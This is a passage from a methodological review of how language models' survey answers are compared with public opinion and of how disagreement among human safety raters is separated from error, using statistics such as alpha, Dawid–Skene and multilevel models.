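OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. Santurkar and colleagues gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with the answers lettered A, B, C and so on. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they read off the probability of each letter and treated these probabilities as the model's response distribution. The score for a set of questions $Q$ is the average of one minus the scaled Wasserstein distance:

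$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}(q), D_{\text{public}}(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

where $N_q$ is the number of answers to question $q$, not counting refusal. A score of 1 is a perfect match, but a score that looks high need not mean much. On the education question, a model that always chose "a top priority" would score 0.79 without reproducing any of the public's disagreement.

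All 60 demographic groups were closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans, though the gaps between groups were modest. One such model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for closeness to liberals and 0.68 for closeness to conservatives. It also usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, including 99% approval of Joe Biden. It would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if scored only against their majority opinions, but it failed to reproduce the disagreement among them that the full distribution shows.

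GlobalOpinionQA extended the method to other countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs, for a total of 2,556. Their formula for a country's distribution of answers has no term for survey weights, so every respondent counts equally. Some of their printed examples include "Don't know" among the lettered answers the model can choose. They measured the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Like total variation, this distance ignores the order of the answers.

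The one Anthropic model tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people in the countries where those languages are mainly spoken.

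Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond had a larger effect, but it could overshoot the survey result. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 74% when asked to answer as a Russian.

### Audits from 2026

Newer models' answers still differ from those of the publics they are compared with. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. They compared the models' answers with weighted distributions from 13 language-country combinations, using Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for the rest, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models answered in English with no country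 mentioned, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37.

Part of that gap comes from the audit's design. The 21,008 results amount to one answer per model, question, country and type of prompt, and a single answer cannot match a divided public. Even the best single answer would leave a gap of 0.21 on the education question and 0.5 on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The audit is therefore better evidence of how prompts change the models' answers than of how far those answers are from a population's. Translating the questions hardly changed GPT-5.4's gap (0.337 before, 0.341 after), but asking it to predict how a person from the country would answer reduced the gap from 0.343 to 0.270.

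Shankar and colleagues used Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories to audit models including GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but consistently misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Asking the questions in local languages helped somewhat. Averaging the results over all topics would have hidden the errors on religion.

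Two other audits give reasons to distrust exact scores. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions to 12 models and tried to place each model on a well-known map of countries' values. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers over repeated runs to the spread over reworded prompts, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The result exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and in those cases a single run could not reliably distinguish the model from the group average. This partly reflects how alike the models are, since similar models raise the ratio even when each one answers consistently. The effect of tone is harder to dismiss, because making the instructions friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. The map also uses each country's average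 answers, so it would put the polarised public and the clustered model from the table above in the same place.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found similar instability in four small models. When one of them reasoned before answering, its average squared difference from US answers was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 when it always took the most probable next word. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

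Libovický also examined how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Comparing answers one question at a time cannot detect such links. In the setting with the closest match on single questions, the links between the model's answers differed from those in the US data by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while the links differed by 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries. A model can therefore give each answer about as often as the public does while combining the answers in ways that few people would.

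### Wording, order and scales

People's survey answers also depend on how the pollster asks. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important, but they supported the idea more strongly when the question described a situation. The team concluded that respondents were unfamiliar with the term rather than indifferent to the value. But describing a situation can also evoke sympathy that the abstract term does not, so the pilot does not show which wording measures the value better.

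Question order also affects answers. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters. About 37% said yes when this question came first. When it came after a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, presumably because they wanted to apply the same rule to both sides.

Middle answers on a survey scale can also be ambiguous. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research showing that respondents choose a middle category both when they moderately agree and when they are undecided. An average treats these answers alike. DIVE's separate "unsure" option reduced this problem. The 2025 paper also cites a finding that a middle category improves measurement on topics where many people are truly neutral but worsens it on polarising ones.

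Labels, like poll results, depend partly on the form used to collect them. In DIVE, for example, the gaps between groups narrowed when the same raters judged harm to others instead of harm to themselves. In 2023, Christoph Kern, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues tested the design of the screen by randomly assigning raters to five versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language. The share of tweets that raters put in these categories differed considerably between versions, and the random assignment makes differences between the raters an unlikely explanation. Jacob Beck and colleagues found in 2024 that judgements also changed with the order in which raters saw the items.

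Adapting a survey for a model can change the wording again. Libovický replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" to make models less likely to refuse to answer. Shankar and colleagues could get the Asian survey questions only in English and had people translate them back into the local languages, so the wording given to the models may have differed from what respondents heard.

Models are also sensitive to the form of the answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had models imitate survey respondents, and reversed the order of the answers or replaced their text with letters. When they read the answer from the probabilities of the first word, as in OpinionQA, agreement between the versions was only 0.27 for the largest models (1 is perfect agreement). When they restricted the models to writing out one of the valid answers, it was 0.74. Santurkar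 and colleagues had checked that their own conclusions held when they reordered the answers, but the later result is a good reason to repeat that check for every new model.

### Does a multiple-choice answer represent what a model says in conversation?

Chatbot users seldom ask multiple-choice questions, so Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that answers to such questions are a poor guide to the opinions users encounter. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had instructed models to pick one of the four. Without that instruction, the two versions of GPT-4 never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant of the ten models gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In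 a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides.

They then asked two models to write blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither switched in the other direction. This pattern resembles *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives as a reason for using open text alongside a five-point scale. The pattern could equally come from a habit of disagreeing in essays. The models date from 2023, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. The essay prompts also still forced the models to take a side.

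In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on 8,000 questions about more than 300 topics. The models' answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions, but less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Models can therefore be consistent on average but unstable on the divisive questions that opinion researchers care about most.

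Another reply is that people's questionnaire answers don't predict their choices well either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that people and models declared with the actions they chose in everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models. This weakens the claim that the gap is unique to AI, but it doesn't make the questionnaire a good substitute for the conversation. Pollsters often want the stated opinion itself, while developers usually want to know what users will read.

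Some researchers therefore keep the survey's topics and drop its answer format. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) takes items from the World Values Survey, lets models answer in free text and uses a second model to classify the stance. The wording of the prompts still matters. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts made by inserting a topic into a fixed sentence with freer prompts written by an AI model. Human judges found the AI-written prompts about as realistic as prompts from real users, and the fixed-sentence prompts less realistic. The same model appeared to take different political positions depending on which set was used, most visibly when the user was supposed to be neutral.

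Open-ended tests also make it harder to compare a model with the public. Pew has measured what share of Americans would make education spending a top priority, but it has not asked a random sample of them to write an essay about it.

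## How can genuine disagreement be told apart from error?

When 45 of 100 raters choose "unsafe", a labelling team has to ask whether some of them were guessing or misread the question, whereas a pollster does not have to decide whether the 45% who oppose a car ban are mistaken. Most labelling teams begin with an agreement coefficient, which cannot tell genuine disagreement from error.

### Guessing and conviction can give the same score

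*Krippendorff's alpha*, one of the most widely used coefficients, compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For simple categories, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of answer pairs on the same item that differ. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance. Alpha pools everyone's labels to calculate chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own mix of labels (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014, *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*).

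In the table, two groups of four raters judge the same five replies (S = safe, U = unsafe).

| Reply | A | B | C | D | | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | S | S | | S | S | S | S |
| 2 | U | U | U | U | | U | U | U | U |
| 3 | U | U | S | S | | U | U | S | S |
| 4 | U | U | S | S | | U | S | U | S |
| 5 | U | U | S | S | | S | U | U | S |

Four raters make six pairs, and four of those pairs disagree on each of replies 3 to 5. Averaged over the five replies, observed disagreement is (0 + 0 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 4/6) / 5 = 0.4. Half of each group's 20 answers are "unsafe", so any answer differs from 10 of the other 19. Expected disagreement is therefore 10/19, or 0.526, and alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.526 = 0.24 for both groups.

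Alpha uses only the number of raters who chose each answer, not who they were. But in the first group, A and B agree on everything, and so do C and D, which suggests two camps with different standards. In the second group, every pair agrees on just one of the three contested replies, which could easily happen if people recognised the obvious cases and guessed the rest. DIVE's overall coefficient was also 0.24, which on its own is consistent with either explanation.

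Coefficients also fall when one answer is rare, as "unsafe" often is. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently will agree on 82% of replies. If half the replies are unsafe, chance agreement is 50% and the coefficient is 0.64. If only 5% are unsafe, chance agreement is 76% and the coefficient drops to 0.25, although the raters are just as accurate. (Passonneau and Carpenter give −0.05 for a similar case, but they use 90% as the rate of agreement, not as each rater's accuracy.) Shared mistakes raise the coefficient, because two raters who misread the instructions in the same way will agree.

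### How split is a single item?

Alpha describes a whole dataset. For a single item, the simplest measure is the *plurality share*, the share of raters who chose the most common answer. *Entropy* takes account of all the answers:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share choosing answer $k$. It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum when the answers are evenly spread, which is 1 for two options and about 1.58 for three.

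| Votes out of 100 | Plurality share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 98 safe, 2 unsafe | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 55 safe, 45 unsafe | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 50 safe, 50 unsafe | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 safe, 25 unsafe, 25 unsure | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The last two rows have the same plurality share but different entropy, because the other half of the raters in the last row are also divided. Both measures help find contested items, but neither shows why raters disagree. For example, entropy would be high on every item if all the raters were guessing.

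### Estimating the truth and the raters' errors together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both the true labels and how often each rater is wrong when neither is known. A team that knew the true labels could calculate the raters' error rates, and with those error rates it could weight the raters' votes to make a good estimate of the true labels. Dawid and Skene were working on patient records, where several doctors may record the same fact differently.

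Their model has a share $\pi_k$ of items in each true category $k$, and a table of error rates for each rater $j$. The entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. Given the answers $y_{ij}$ to item $i$, the probability that its true category is $k$ is

$$P(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

The procedure usually starts with the majority-vote labels. It calculates each rater's error table against those labels, uses the tables to re-estimate the labels, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

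The weighted result can overturn the majority. In an example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of replies are unsafe. Two raters call a reply unsafe, but they catch only 75% and 65% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 40% and 30% of safe ones. A third rater, who catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%, calls it safe. The score for "unsafe" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 and the score for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768, so the probability that the reply is unsafe is 11%. The model also gives no weight to raters whose answers are unrelated to the truth. A rater who is biased but consistent still contributes information, because the model can correct for the bias.

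All of this assumes that each item has one true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) names conditional independence as the key assumption, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's. The assumption fails when raters split into two camps, because one rater's answer then helps predict the answers of others in the same camp.

### Three raters with a different standard

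Suppose ten raters judge 100 chatbot replies and nobody makes a mistake. Forty replies are plainly safe, 30 are plainly unsafe, and 30 contain mild insults. Seven raters consider mild insults safe and three consider them unsafe.

The majority vote labels the 30 insulting replies "safe", making 70 safe and 30 unsafe. The seven raters match these labels on every reply. The three catch every unsafe reply but also flag 30 of the 70 "safe" ones, so the model estimates their false-alarm rate at 43% and their overall accuracy at 70%. Because the seven appear perfect and the three unreliable, the seven outweigh the three when the model re-estimates the labels. The probability that an insulting reply is unsafe falls from 30%, based on the original votes, to practically zero.

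A rater who flagged 30 of the 70 "safe" replies at random would have the same error table as these three. A project that dropped everyone below 80% accuracy would remove all three and end up with perfect agreement. But the raw answers suggest that the three are not making independent mistakes. Independent mistakes at that rate would lead all three to flag the same "safe" reply in about five or six cases, but they do so in 30.

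In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) allow each group of raters its own true label for each item while estimating how often each person answers carelessly. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with five labels on each of 500 items. As the groups differed on more items, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and similar models stayed accurate for the larger group but became less accurate for the smaller one, which is inevitable when a method gives each item only one label. The more informative result is that NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a single-truth model that descends from Dawid–Skene.

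NUTMEG needs enough data on each group. When the smaller group made up 30% of raters, NUTMEG recovered that group's labels with 92% accuracy from five labels per item, but at 10% of raters it would have needed more than 15. Its users also have to know which group each rater belongs to, and the model assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer when paying attention. That assumption fits the demographic groups in DIVE poorly, since agreement was only 0.33 even in one of the most cohesive groups. On real ratings, cleaning the data with NUTMEG improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

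### What data would separate the sources?

Chew and colleagues divide a label into more parts. Their model already contained a shared value $\mu_j$ for item $j$ and a rater's own stable interpretation $\delta_{ij}$. They split the rest into the item's difficulty $\beta_j$, the rater's general tendency $\rho_i$ (such as being strict or careless on every item), and the rater's momentary inconsistency $\sigma_{ijt}$ on occasion $t$, which includes the effects of tiredness and distraction.

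The data needed to separate these are easiest to see with numerical harm scores. Subtracting an item's average score from a rater's score for that item leaves a remainder of roughly $\rho_i + \delta_{ij} + \sigma_{ijt}$. If the three parts are unrelated, averaging the products of pairs of remainders gives the following.

| Remainders multiplied | What the average estimates |
|---|---|
| Same rater, two different items | Var(ρ) |
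| Same rater, same item, two occasions | Var(ρ) + Var(δ) |
| One score by itself (squared) | Var(ρ) + Var(δ) + Var(σ) |

Subtracting the first row from the second isolates personal interpretation, and subtracting the second from the third isolates inconsistency. If each person judges each item only once, the second row is missing, and the data give only the sum of personal interpretation and inconsistency. In the ideal study, therefore, many raters all judge the same items, then judge some of them again after forgetting their first answers.

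Even that study cannot fully separate difficulty from the shared value, because both are properties of the item. If every rater believes a well-written falsehood about a medicine, the ratings look the same as they would for a true statement. Only an outside check, such as asking a pharmacist, will reveal the error.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct check is to give raters the same items again. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains that this suits subjective tasks because people may name different favourite ice creams, but each should name the same one when asked again. *ARTICLE* also estimates a rater's quality from self-consistency, to avoid penalising sincere differences of opinion. The check is rare in language research. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of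 more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported it.

They then tried it themselves, with 50 items from each of four tasks and 16 raters who came back after two weeks. The raters repeated their own answers only 74% of the time. On offensive language, raters agreed with themselves on 74.4% of items and with each other on 68.3%. If there were no stable differences between people, the two figures would be about equal. Raters disagreed with each other on 31.7% of items and with themselves on 25.6%, so about four-fifths of the disagreement between raters could have arisen without any lasting difference of opinion. The team had picked items that earlier raters disagreed on, so answers to ordinary items would probably be steadier.

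Abercrombie and colleagues proposed considering whether people agree with themselves alongside whether they agree with each other. When people agree with themselves but not with each other, the likely cause is differing perspectives. When they do neither, the item is probably ambiguous or the work is poor. Their own test did not support this. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and the categories had no significant relation to the agreement scores. But the researchers also had trouble agreeing on the categories, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language, so the result may reflect the difficulty of sorting the items as much as a problem with the proposal.

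Other repeat studies support this. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where raters identified techniques of social influence in texts, average alpha was 0.44 between a person's first and second labels and 0.32 between different people. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), first-round correlations between raters on 250 texts were no stronger than 0.24. When two raters scored the same texts again, the correlation between them was 0.68, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. Some of that rise was expected, because the texts included some with scores more than 50 points apart, and extreme gaps tend to shrink on a second rating. But a team that had stopped after the first round would have mistaken temporary disagreement for lasting disagreement.

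A changed answer is not always a mistake, because the rater may have learned something or the item may be borderline by that rater's own standard. A repeated answer also doesn't show that the rater has thought about it. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found that three AI models repeated their own labels for passages of Sumerian myth far more reliably (kappa of 0.50 to 0.85) than one human expert did after weeks or months (0.17 to 0.29). The models repeated the task almost immediately and there was only one expert, so the comparison is rough. Still, a rater who pastes every item into a chatbot could do very well on a consistency check.

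### Attention checks and response times

Attention checks catch raters who guess on most items but often miss occasional lapses. A rater who guesses on one item in five has a 59% chance of passing five yes-or-no checks in a row. Attention checks also don't show whether an attentive rater has understood the instructions for harder items.

Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that three raters spent almost the same time on tweets they all agreed about as on tweets they completely disagreed about. They also sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, and the study concludes that speed and quality "evolve independently". A fixed minimum time would therefore flag raters who had become faster with experience. These results cover only ordinary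 variation in speed among three people, so they don't show that someone who finishes a long conversation in five seconds has rated it carefully.

### Asking raters to review their reasons

Repeating an item shows whether a person's answer is stable. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) also asked whether people still accepted their reasons for an answer. Four trained raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four raters judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error for an item only if everyone who chose it rejected all of their own reasons for it.

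According to the first sentence of one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents; according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. Only one rater labelled the pair a contradiction, giving the reason that the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". On review, the same rater rejected this reason, presumably after noticing that a minimum price does not set a maximum. The label is an error under the team's definition, even though two of the other three raters accepted the reason.

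| Labels kept | Alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those the rater still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most peers accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

In 188 of the 500 items (38%), raters rejected at least one label they had chosen. Part of the rise in alpha is automatic, because removing unusual labels reduces disagreement. The last column is better evidence that genuine variation remains, since many items still had more than one label defended by at least one rater who had chosen it.

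The study also tested whether unpopular labels are usually wrong. All the items already had labels from 100 crowd workers. Of the 100 labels with the least support in that crowd, only 35 were errors, meaning that the VariErr raters who gave them had later rejected them. When the study instead chose the 100 labels whose reasons the fewest of the other three raters accepted, 47 were errors. GPT-4 found 46 errors in 100 when shown the reasons. Deleting the least popular labels would thus have removed more defensible labels than errors.

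For safety work, self-review protects a lone dissenter better than peer review, which can repeat the mistake made with the three strict raters. But people may change their minds either because the other reasons persuade them or because they see they are outnumbered, and someone who misunderstands the policy may sincerely defend a wrong label twice. Self-review is also slow. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item for the four raters combined.

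Chew and colleagues tested their framework on VariErr by measuring how much the acceptance of a reason depended on the item, the author, the judge, and the particular pairing of author and judge. They concluded that individual truths describe the task better than one shared truth, but their figures do not clearly support this. Their formal criterion for individual truths was that differences between authors and between pairings should be much larger than differences between items. Instead, the variance was 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for authors. The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges, and mainly reflects that some people accept reasons more readily than others. All of these figures are rough because there were only four raters. Chew and colleagues themselves call such patterns "evidence toward, not a proof of" genuine variation, since two people may also agree because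 they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

### Modelling each rater's implicit policy

Written reasons take time and may not reflect how people decide. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead infers a rater's working rules from the labels alone. The researchers had GPT-4o list safety-related features in a set of texts, such as a mention of ammunition, and reduced these to 483 concepts. Software marks which concepts each text contains. For each rater, the researchers then fit a simple model that predicts "safe" unless certain concepts, or combinations of concepts, are present. Because every rater's model draws on the same concepts, they can compare two raters by listing the rules that only one of them seems to use.

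Most of the validation used AI models as raters. In one test, GPT-4o labelled texts twice, once told to treat weapons as safe and once told to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules correctly lacked weapon features in the first case and drug features in the second. In another test, GPT-4o edited texts to remove the features that had led to an "unsafe" prediction, and the AI rater's new label usually matched the new prediction. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the rules use features that influenced the rater, though some edits only added a disclaimer.

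The paper claims more than 80% accuracy, but the figures for individual AI raters ranged from 71% to 83% on BeaverTails and from 74% to 80% on WildGuard's data. On WildGuard's data, the rule-based version caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the raters had marked unsafe, so the rules leave out much of what these raters objected to.

Oesterling and colleagues then fitted models to the human raters in DICES-350 and compared their rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. They found patterns that they assign to three causes:

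- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the user was offensive but the chatbot's reply was harmless. The researchers classify this as a failure to follow the task, which clearer instructions should fix.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a friendly follow-up question instead of refusing. The policy did not say whether that was acceptable, so the remedy is to clarify it.
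- Rules fitted to the majority votes of different groups also differed. Millennials, for example, tended to object when the chatbot responded kindly to a flat-earth claim and changed the subject, and older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers treat this as a difference in values, which calls for a decision about whose view should count.

The fitted models produce the rules, but the researchers have to decide which cause each rule belongs to, and this can be difficult. A rater who marks a bland reply to a racist user as unsafe may have judged the user instead of the chatbot, or may believe that a chatbot should challenge racism. The vote is the same either way. Oesterling and colleagues accept that their method shows which raters disagree about what, but not why. A team could investigate the cause by restating the instruction and asking raters to label those items again. Raters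 who had misread it should change their answers, while those who object to bland replies should not. The results may also reflect some careless work, because the data Oesterling and colleagues describe include all 123 raters, even the 19 whom the DICES team had removed.

### When each person has answered only once

Most safety datasets, including DICES-350, have one judgement per person per item, but a long record of each person's judgements can partly make up for this. The three strict raters never saw the same reply twice, but each flagged 30 similar replies, which is very unlikely to be accidental. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how many labels it takes for such a pattern to show. A program given one label and its written reason could tell which of VariErr's four raters had produced them 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. Given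 50 labels and reasons from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from writing habits, such as the length of the reasons, so the program would probably need more labels if it had no reasons to read.

A long record of a rater's answers shows the standard they generally apply, but it can't settle whether a particular vote was an error. If 98 people call a reply safe and two call it unsafe, the two may have clicked the wrong button or noticed something the others missed. Their other answers can only make one explanation more likely. In many crowdsourced projects the record is also short, because each person judges a few dozen items and leaves.

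Repeating some items takes less rater time than collecting reasons for all of them. At two minutes per conversation, repeating a tenth of DICES-350 would have added about 70 minutes to each rater's 12 hours. The 35 repeats would measure one rater's self-agreement only to within about 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise to decide whom to exclude. Across all 123 raters, though, they would give a good estimate of how much of the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

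## Why do people disagree about what is unsafe?

Repeating items can show how much disagreement persists, but not what causes it. Some people may be stricter about everything, or an item may touch on something that matters to one person and not to another. To compare these explanations, researchers need to have many people judge the same items and to know something about those people.

### What predicts a harm rating?

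In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected such data on requests people might send to a chatbot. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. One series begins with a question about the legal steps for buying a gun and ends with a request for a guide to smuggling and selling guns. A search program then chose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts to cover many kinds of harm, with a target of 64% from the middle of the range.

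The 100 raters, all in the United States, each judged all 150 prompts. They imagined that an AI assistant had answered helpfully and accurately, and rated the potential harm from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). For prompts between these two examples, they used their own values and judgement. They also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy, social media use and experience of toxic behaviour online. Raters disagreed most on prompts written to be moderately or fairly harmful, such as one that asked which objects academic studies most often record in cases of self-harm.

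Li and colleagues measured how well different predictors accounted for the 15,000 ratings, using the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is a rating, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all ratings. The share is 0 if the predictions are no better than that average and 1 if they are perfect.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
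|---|---|
| Prompt features, such as child harm or crime | 27.3% |
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Prompt features and rater traits together | about 31% |

Raters gave higher ratings to prompts about harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to prompts about psychological or social harm. Ratings were also higher among people who had seen more toxicity online or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and more educated raters. Ethnicity, income, religion and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

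Prompt features explain 27% of the variance, mostly because raters broadly agree on which prompts are worse. This doesn't explain why raters differ over the same prompt, so the trait figures are easier to interpret as shares of the disagreement alone. In a further test, a richer description of each prompt's text explained 39% of the variance, which leaves at most about 61% for differences between raters on the same prompt. Traits and their combinations account for roughly a ninth of that 61%.

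Even the 6.9% figure may be too high. The study's 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people, and the trait models adjusted for differences between prompts but not between individual raters. Each person's 150 ratings therefore counted as separate pieces of evidence about the effect of, say, education. There are 78 ways to pair the 13 traits, so some of the rise from 2.3% to 6.9% probably reflects chance patterns among these raters.

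Most of the variance remains unexplained. Some of it is probably stable personal judgement that the questionnaires missed, and some is inconsistency. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so the data cannot separate the two. The share of variance that prompt features and rater traits each explain also depends on the choice of prompts. With more extreme prompts, prompt features would probably have explained more and rater traits less.

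### Small average effects and large splits

A trait such as education has the same value for all of a rater's 150 answers. On its own, it can explain only why one person gives higher scores overall than another, not why someone is strict about drugs but relaxed about weapons.

Suppose two equally large groups rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Their averages match on 144 prompts, but on the other six, one group averages 80 and the other 30. Over all the prompts, the average gap is only two points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 (a variance of 900), group membership explains

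$$\frac{(2/2)^2}{900} \approx 0.1\%$$

of the variance. Even a model that knew the gap on every prompt would explain only

$$\frac{6}{150} \times \frac{(50/2)^2}{900} \approx 2.8\%$$

But if a team counted average ratings above 50 as unsafe, the two groups would give opposite labels to all six prompts. If the groups' ratings were swapped on three of the six, the average gap would disappear, but the groups would still label all six differently.

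Li and colleagues looked for rater traits that mattered more for some kinds of prompt than for others, and found many small effects. The largest was 0.036 of a standard deviation, for a rater and a prompt each one standard deviation above average on the relevant measures. But the analysis used broad categories such as sexual content, so it could miss a large disagreement over a particular prompt.

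Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree" unsafe, a wider gap than in the earlier analysis of the same conversation. Groups can differ this much on a few items and still differ negligibly on average.

### Combinations of race, gender and age

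Homan and colleagues also looked for broader patterns in DICES by combining its sets of conversations, which gave them 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. They used a *multilevel model*, which estimates the effects of groups while allowing for how strict each rater is overall and how unsafe raters in general find each conversation. This makes it less likely that one very strict person will make a whole group look strict.

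With gender, age and education held constant, the main ethnic groups did not clearly differ in how likely they were to call a conversation unsafe. When the model allowed the effect of ethnicity to differ by gender, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so, and East Asian women were less likely. An analysis of ethnicity or gender alone would have missed this, because the gap between women and men was in opposite directions in the two groups.

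Some of the other results are weaker than their wording suggests. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, which the paper calls "staggering", but there were only ten Indigenous raters in total, and the 95% interval of 0.79 to 15.71 is consistent with no difference. The paper also describes age as a strong predictor but contradicts itself about the direction. It reports in one place that older generations give fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters are more likely to choose "unsafe".

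Adding the combinations raised the variance explained by the model's general predictors from 28.1% to 29.7%. Once the model also accounted for individual raters and conversations, it explained 60.4% of the variance with or without the combinations. The combinations may therefore describe particular groups better, but they add little overall. The 28.1% cannot be compared with the 2.3% in PluriHarms, because it includes the effect of the data collection round. Ratings differed most between rounds, and the last round had different conversations, more of which were unsafe.

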